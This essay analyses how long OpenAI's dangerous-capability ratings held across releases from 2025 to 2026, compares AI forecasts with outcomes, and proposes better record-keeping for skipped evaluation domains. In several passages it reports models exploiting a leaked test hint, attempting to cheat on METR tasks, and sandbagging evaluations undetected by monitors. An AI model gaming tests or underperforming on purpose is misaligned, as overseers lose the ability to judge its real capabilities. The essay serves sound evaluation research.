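If nobody tests a domain, wrong judgments about it can't be counted. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed what eight developers had reported about four domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment, which includes models hiding what they are trying to do. In 15 of the 32 combinations of developer and domain, the institute found no mention of a test, though some of those developers may have run tests without publishing them. Developers can also leave gaps within a domain they do test. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at length on biology but ran no tests for chemical risk. If a later model from one of these developers proves dangerous in an untested field, nobody will be able to tell from earlier results when the ability arrived.

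Reversals also get more attention than findings that hold. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it published an announcement the next day. That same month, it reported in only a short passage of a system card that its updated GPT-5.6 models had kept their July ratings. Someone recalling the year from memory would probably remember only the announcement.

Developers have also rewritten their thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) defined Critical cyber capability partly as finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities of every severity "across all software projects". The current definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. GPT-6 Astra broke into two well-defended targets in OpenAI's expert tests, so it almost certainly would not meet the older definition's requirement for all software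 projects. It might still have qualified in 2023 under an alternative condition about devising new attack strategies, which OpenAI has kept nearly word for word.

The current definition of High may be harder to meet for AI research than the 2023 one. Under the 2023 framework's model autonomy category, a model reached High if it could do open-ended machine learning work on OpenAI's own code that was a significant step toward self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a single code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. The current High level requires an effect like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Some models that OpenAI rated below High in 2025 might have met the 2023 definition.

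OpenAI may change the tests behind a rating even when the threshold stays the same. For Astra, it replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability with three new ones. In one of the retired tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some training versions of its models had inferred that only one would bind, because the name of a variable in the test environment included "single_true".

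Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how its refusals are scored. On 60 questions about hands-on biological know-how, Astra answered 63% correctly, which is below OpenAI's alert threshold of 80%. If refusals count as correct, the score is 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the cautious choice, but another company could have used the lower one and reported a result below the threshold.

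### How long OpenAI's findings lasted

The following count is original and doesn't come from any published study. It covers ten OpenAI releases from January 2025 to November 2026 and takes the most capable model in each. It leaves out the 2024 models and some intermediate releases. The rules are:

- Every rating below the top of the scale implies a finding that the model had not reached the next level. A High rating, for example, implies "below Critical".
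- A finding counts as *overtaken* if OpenAI rated a later model at the next level or above within 12 months. It counts as *held* if 12 months passed first, and as *too recent* if neither had happened by December 5, 2026.
- If OpenAI named a model as its first to reach a level, all its earlier releases count as below that level.
- Ratings from before the April 2025 rewrite carry over to the closest new category, so "below High" for model autonomy becomes "below High" for AI self-improvement.
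- A "(p)" means that the only ratings to overtake the finding within 12 months were precautionary.

The most recent ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its card for GPT-6 Astra, and its card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The count assumes that the biological rating stayed at High between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* fits that assumption, since it describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's.

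| Release | Biological and chemical | Cyberattack | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium: overtaken (p) | Low: overtaken | Medium: held |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium: overtaken (p) | Medium: overtaken (p) | Medium: held |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High: overtaken (p) | Below High: overtaken (p) | Below High: held |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High: held | Below High: overtaken (p) | Below High: held |
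| GPT-5, August 2025 | High: held | Below High: overtaken (p) | Below High: held |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | High: too recent | Below High: overtaken | Below High: overtaken |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | High: too recent | High: overtaken | Below High: overtaken |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High: too recent | High: overtaken | Below High: overtaken |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High: too recent | Critical: top level | Below High: overtaken |
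| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High: too recent | Critical: top level | High: too recent |

OpenAI also rated o3-mini and deep research Medium for persuasion. It dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody can score those two findings. Of the other 28 findings, 15 were overtaken by later models, seven held, and six are too recent to judge.

A fair failure rate includes only findings that are at least 12 months old. A finding can count as overtaken within its first year but as held only after 12 months, so all the newer findings that have been decided are failures. Including them gives 15 overtaken out of 22 decided findings, or 68%, which is too high.

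| Age of finding | Findings | Overtaken, including precautionary ratings | Overtaken, firm ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 months | 15 | 8 (53%) | 1 (7%) |
| Under 12 months | 13 | 7 so far | 7 so far |
| All | 28 | 15 so far (54%) | 8 so far (29%) |

The difference between 53% and 7% comes from two precautionary decisions, to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyberattack. In cyberattack, the strict figure understates how often the old findings proved wrong. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, which is well beyond High, but GPT-5's finding was then almost 13 months old and ChatGPT agent's almost 14, so both fell outside the 12-month limit. With a 14-month limit, the strict count would rise from one to three.

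In biology the strict reading is easier to defend. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described Astra's High rating as precautionary and wrote that laboratory studies might yet change it. Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, far above the alert threshold of 31%. On the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, it scored only 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct, against an alert threshold of 54%. One version of o3 had scored 43% on that test in April 2025.

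The results also differed widely by domain. Of the 15 older findings, later models overtook all five in cyberattack, three of five in biology and none of the five in AI self-improvement. In September, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, and the company still placed it below the alert threshold for High in self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. It called that model the first at this level that it had released outside the company, so an internal model could have got there earlier. In the summer of 2026, before these ratings, someone could reasonably have concluded from the older findings that self-improvement was the safest domain to skip.

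### How far to trust the count

The 15 overtaken findings came from only five events: OpenAI's models moved up to Medium, High and then Critical in cyberattack, to High in biology and to High in self-improvement. Each time, one new rating overtook the findings for every release since the previous level. If the 15 older findings were independent, the 95% interval around 53% would run from about 30% to 75%. They aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

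Frequent releases could also distort the result, because a company that releases several models just before a crossing adds several failures at once. Counting days instead of releases avoids this. The share of days from o3-mini's release to December 5, 2025 on which the finding then in force would fail within a year was 100% for cyberattack, 54% for biology and 6% for self-improvement, which again averages 53%.

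OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its definitions makes little difference either. OpenAI made five of the 15 findings under the old definitions, but later ratings under the new ones determined whether they held. Without those five, later models overtook five of the remaining ten. Shortening the time limit matters more. Within six months, later models overtook four or five of the 15, depending on whether one counts GPT-5's cyber finding, which lasted almost exactly six months.

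Some of the overtaken findings were not bad judgments. When OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology, it wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future, and three months later they did, at least by its precautionary standard. It had given a similar warning with deep research. Leaving out those two findings lowers the rate slightly, to six of 13. OpenAI gave no such warning about cyberattack in April 2025. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could get through either of its two simulated networks, even with hints, and an outside tester, Pattern Labs, concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A developer could fairly have described those results as far from the threshold, but the finding held for only ten months.

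OpenAI tested each release in all three domains, so none of these findings was a decision to skip one. The count measures how often a developer that reused a finding for a year would have relied on an outdated one. It doesn't measure how often that developer would have released a dangerous model, let alone how often anyone would have been harmed.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds would make a useful comparison because the company publishes them alongside its capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute records seven "not reached" findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro across CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated research and deceptive behavior. The model had crossed one alert threshold, for helping people carry out cyberattacks, without reaching the capability threshold above it. But results for a single model can't show how long such findings hold. Counting how often they are later overturned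 would require results for the same thresholds over several releases, with crossed alerts counted separately.

### Forecasts compared with events

A decision to skip a domain is an implicit forecast, so the track record of explicit forecasts is relevant. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress. He had made some of them on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, so he could compare himself with AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the predictions of AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI progresses very quickly. Cotra revisited one of her own forecasts after only seven weeks.

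| Subject | Forecaster | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd, 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
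| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open math problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Forecasting survey, 2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
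| Time horizon at 50% success | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November 2026 |

Most of these forecasts underestimated AI progress, and they missed by more than the ones that overestimated it. In odds of success, Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by a factor of about 30, while the two SWE-bench forecasts were too high by a factor of about two or less. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro than most forecasters, so the typical forecast for those tests was further off than his. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open math problem by the end of 2027.

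Todd traces his early errors mainly to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. He also underestimated how much progress a small rise in a low score represents, which is the same mistake testers make when they dismiss a low score. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate from then on. If he is right, testers could avoid some of the error by reading old scores correctly.

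Todd's comparison tends to make forecasters look too slow. He published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had more than two months to run. A forecast that is too low can be identified as soon as events pass it, but one that is too high can't be identified until its deadline. For example, his own forecast that revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still be too high. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he included the ones he got wrong.

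Cotra's case shows how hard it can be to judge a forecast early. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half her figure with ten months to go. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and made a new guess of more than 100 hours. So far her January forecast looks better than her correction, although METR's November figure of up to 27 hours isn't strictly comparable because it comes from different tasks than the ones she had in mind.

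By the summer of 2026, the outcomes had become hard to measure. According to R&D World, a trade publication, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A forecast of 24 hours would have been too high by the first method and too low by the other two.

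AI 2027 provides the clearest contrary evidence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later raised to about 75% in a preliminary update. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than they had expected, and AI was also speeding up research less than scheduled, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

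AI 2027 was an unusually aggressive scenario, so its errors don't cancel out those of the cautious majority, but they do show that a forecaster can't assume AI will beat every expectation. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had also been a little too optimistic. He estimated that developments they had predicted within six months tended to take six to 18.

### Whether benchmark errors carry over to danger

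Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects much more accurately than its test scores. They greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at math and coding, slightly underestimated how fast its use at work would grow, and were mostly right that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now. Test scores can rise as soon as a company trains a better model, while economic change also depends on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. The risk of skipping a domain therefore depends on whether the danger there can grow as soon as models improve or only as people adopt them.

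In cyberattack, models' real-world abilities have tracked their test scores more closely. Astra excelled on benchmarks and also broke into a widely used browser, so anyone who underestimated models' hacking scores in 2025 would also have underestimated what they could do to real software. OpenAI also had Astra take apart compiled programs without seeing their source code. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra fully solved 99% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier.

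Over the same two months, progress on OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability was much slower, so a developer that assumed Astra's leap in hacking would carry over to these skills would have been wrong. In one test, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package, and is scored on how closely its ranking matches laboratory results. Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, against an alert threshold of 0.600. On predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On ranking which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, it rose from 0.43 to 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

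However, the biological results are mixed. SecureBio asked models to reproduce biological AI systems from published papers. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of the published performance, and a version of Astra without safety training reached 83%. Forecasters have underestimated progress most often on computer-based work like this. OpenAI also admits that choosing alert thresholds for its new tests is difficult. It based the three newest thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so whether a model falls below them depends heavily on those experts' judgment.

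A finding may also hold only because the model did less than its best, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in tests, Astra could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI doesn't present this as evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests. Mowshowitz raises the concern about GPT-6.2, whose scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, although he doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating. If models began sandbagging, the count would show more findings holding, but those findings would be less reliable.

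Errors in forecasting benchmark scores are good evidence about domains where the harmful work happens on a computer and a program can score it. They are much weaker evidence about laboratory skills, and almost no evidence about how often a real attacker would succeed.

### A rate, and the records that would narrow it

When a developer reuses a finding for a year, OpenAI's record supports an error rate of roughly 30% to 55%. The lower figure counts only firm ratings, and the upper one includes precautionary ratings. Both use all 28 findings and count the six undecided ones as having held, so they are more likely to be too low than too high for this period. The older findings alone give 7%, which is too low to use as the bottom of the range because it depends heavily on a 12-month limit that expired just before OpenAI's firm cyber rating. But the range describes one company over less than two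 years of very fast progress, and the rate in any single domain could be close to 0% or 100%.

Decisions to skip a domain should hold up better than the findings in this count, but how much better is unknown. Developers mostly skip the domains where models look weakest, and those findings ought to last longer than average. However, cyberattack was the weakest of o3-mini's four domains, and its Low rating was the shortest-lived finding in the count. A Medium rating overtook it in less than four weeks, though Medium required no new restrictions on release.

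Developers could narrow the range by recording each decision to skip a domain when they make it. Each record would include the domain, the older result and its test date, the exact wording of the threshold, and the reason for skipping. It would also estimate the probability that the new model is already over the threshold, and the probability that some model will be over it within six or 12 months. OpenAI said in its 2023 framework that it would forecast how risks would develop and regularly update a scorecard. Forecasts with dates and probabilities would let outsiders check whether events that a company gives a 5% chance happen about one time in 20.

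Records alone wouldn't reveal errors in domains that nobody goes back to test. To find those errors, developers could pick a few skipped domains at random after each release and test them in depth. If they ran 60 such tests and found no model over its threshold, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 5%. If each test took a specialist team three weeks, the total would be 180 weeks, or 30 weeks for each of six companies. That is a lot of work, but the companies could spread it over several years, and each test would also be useful in its own right.

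It would also help to keep old models and old tests available. If a new test finds a dangerous ability in this year's model, running it on last year's would show whether the earlier finding was wrong from the start or had only become outdated. A developer should respond to a wrong finding with better tests and to an outdated one with more frequent tests. When a company replaces a test or rewrites a threshold, it could apply both versions to at least one model, so that readers can compare results from before and after the change. OpenAI did this when it retired its biology tests, publishing Astra's scores on them one last time alongside the results of the new tests.
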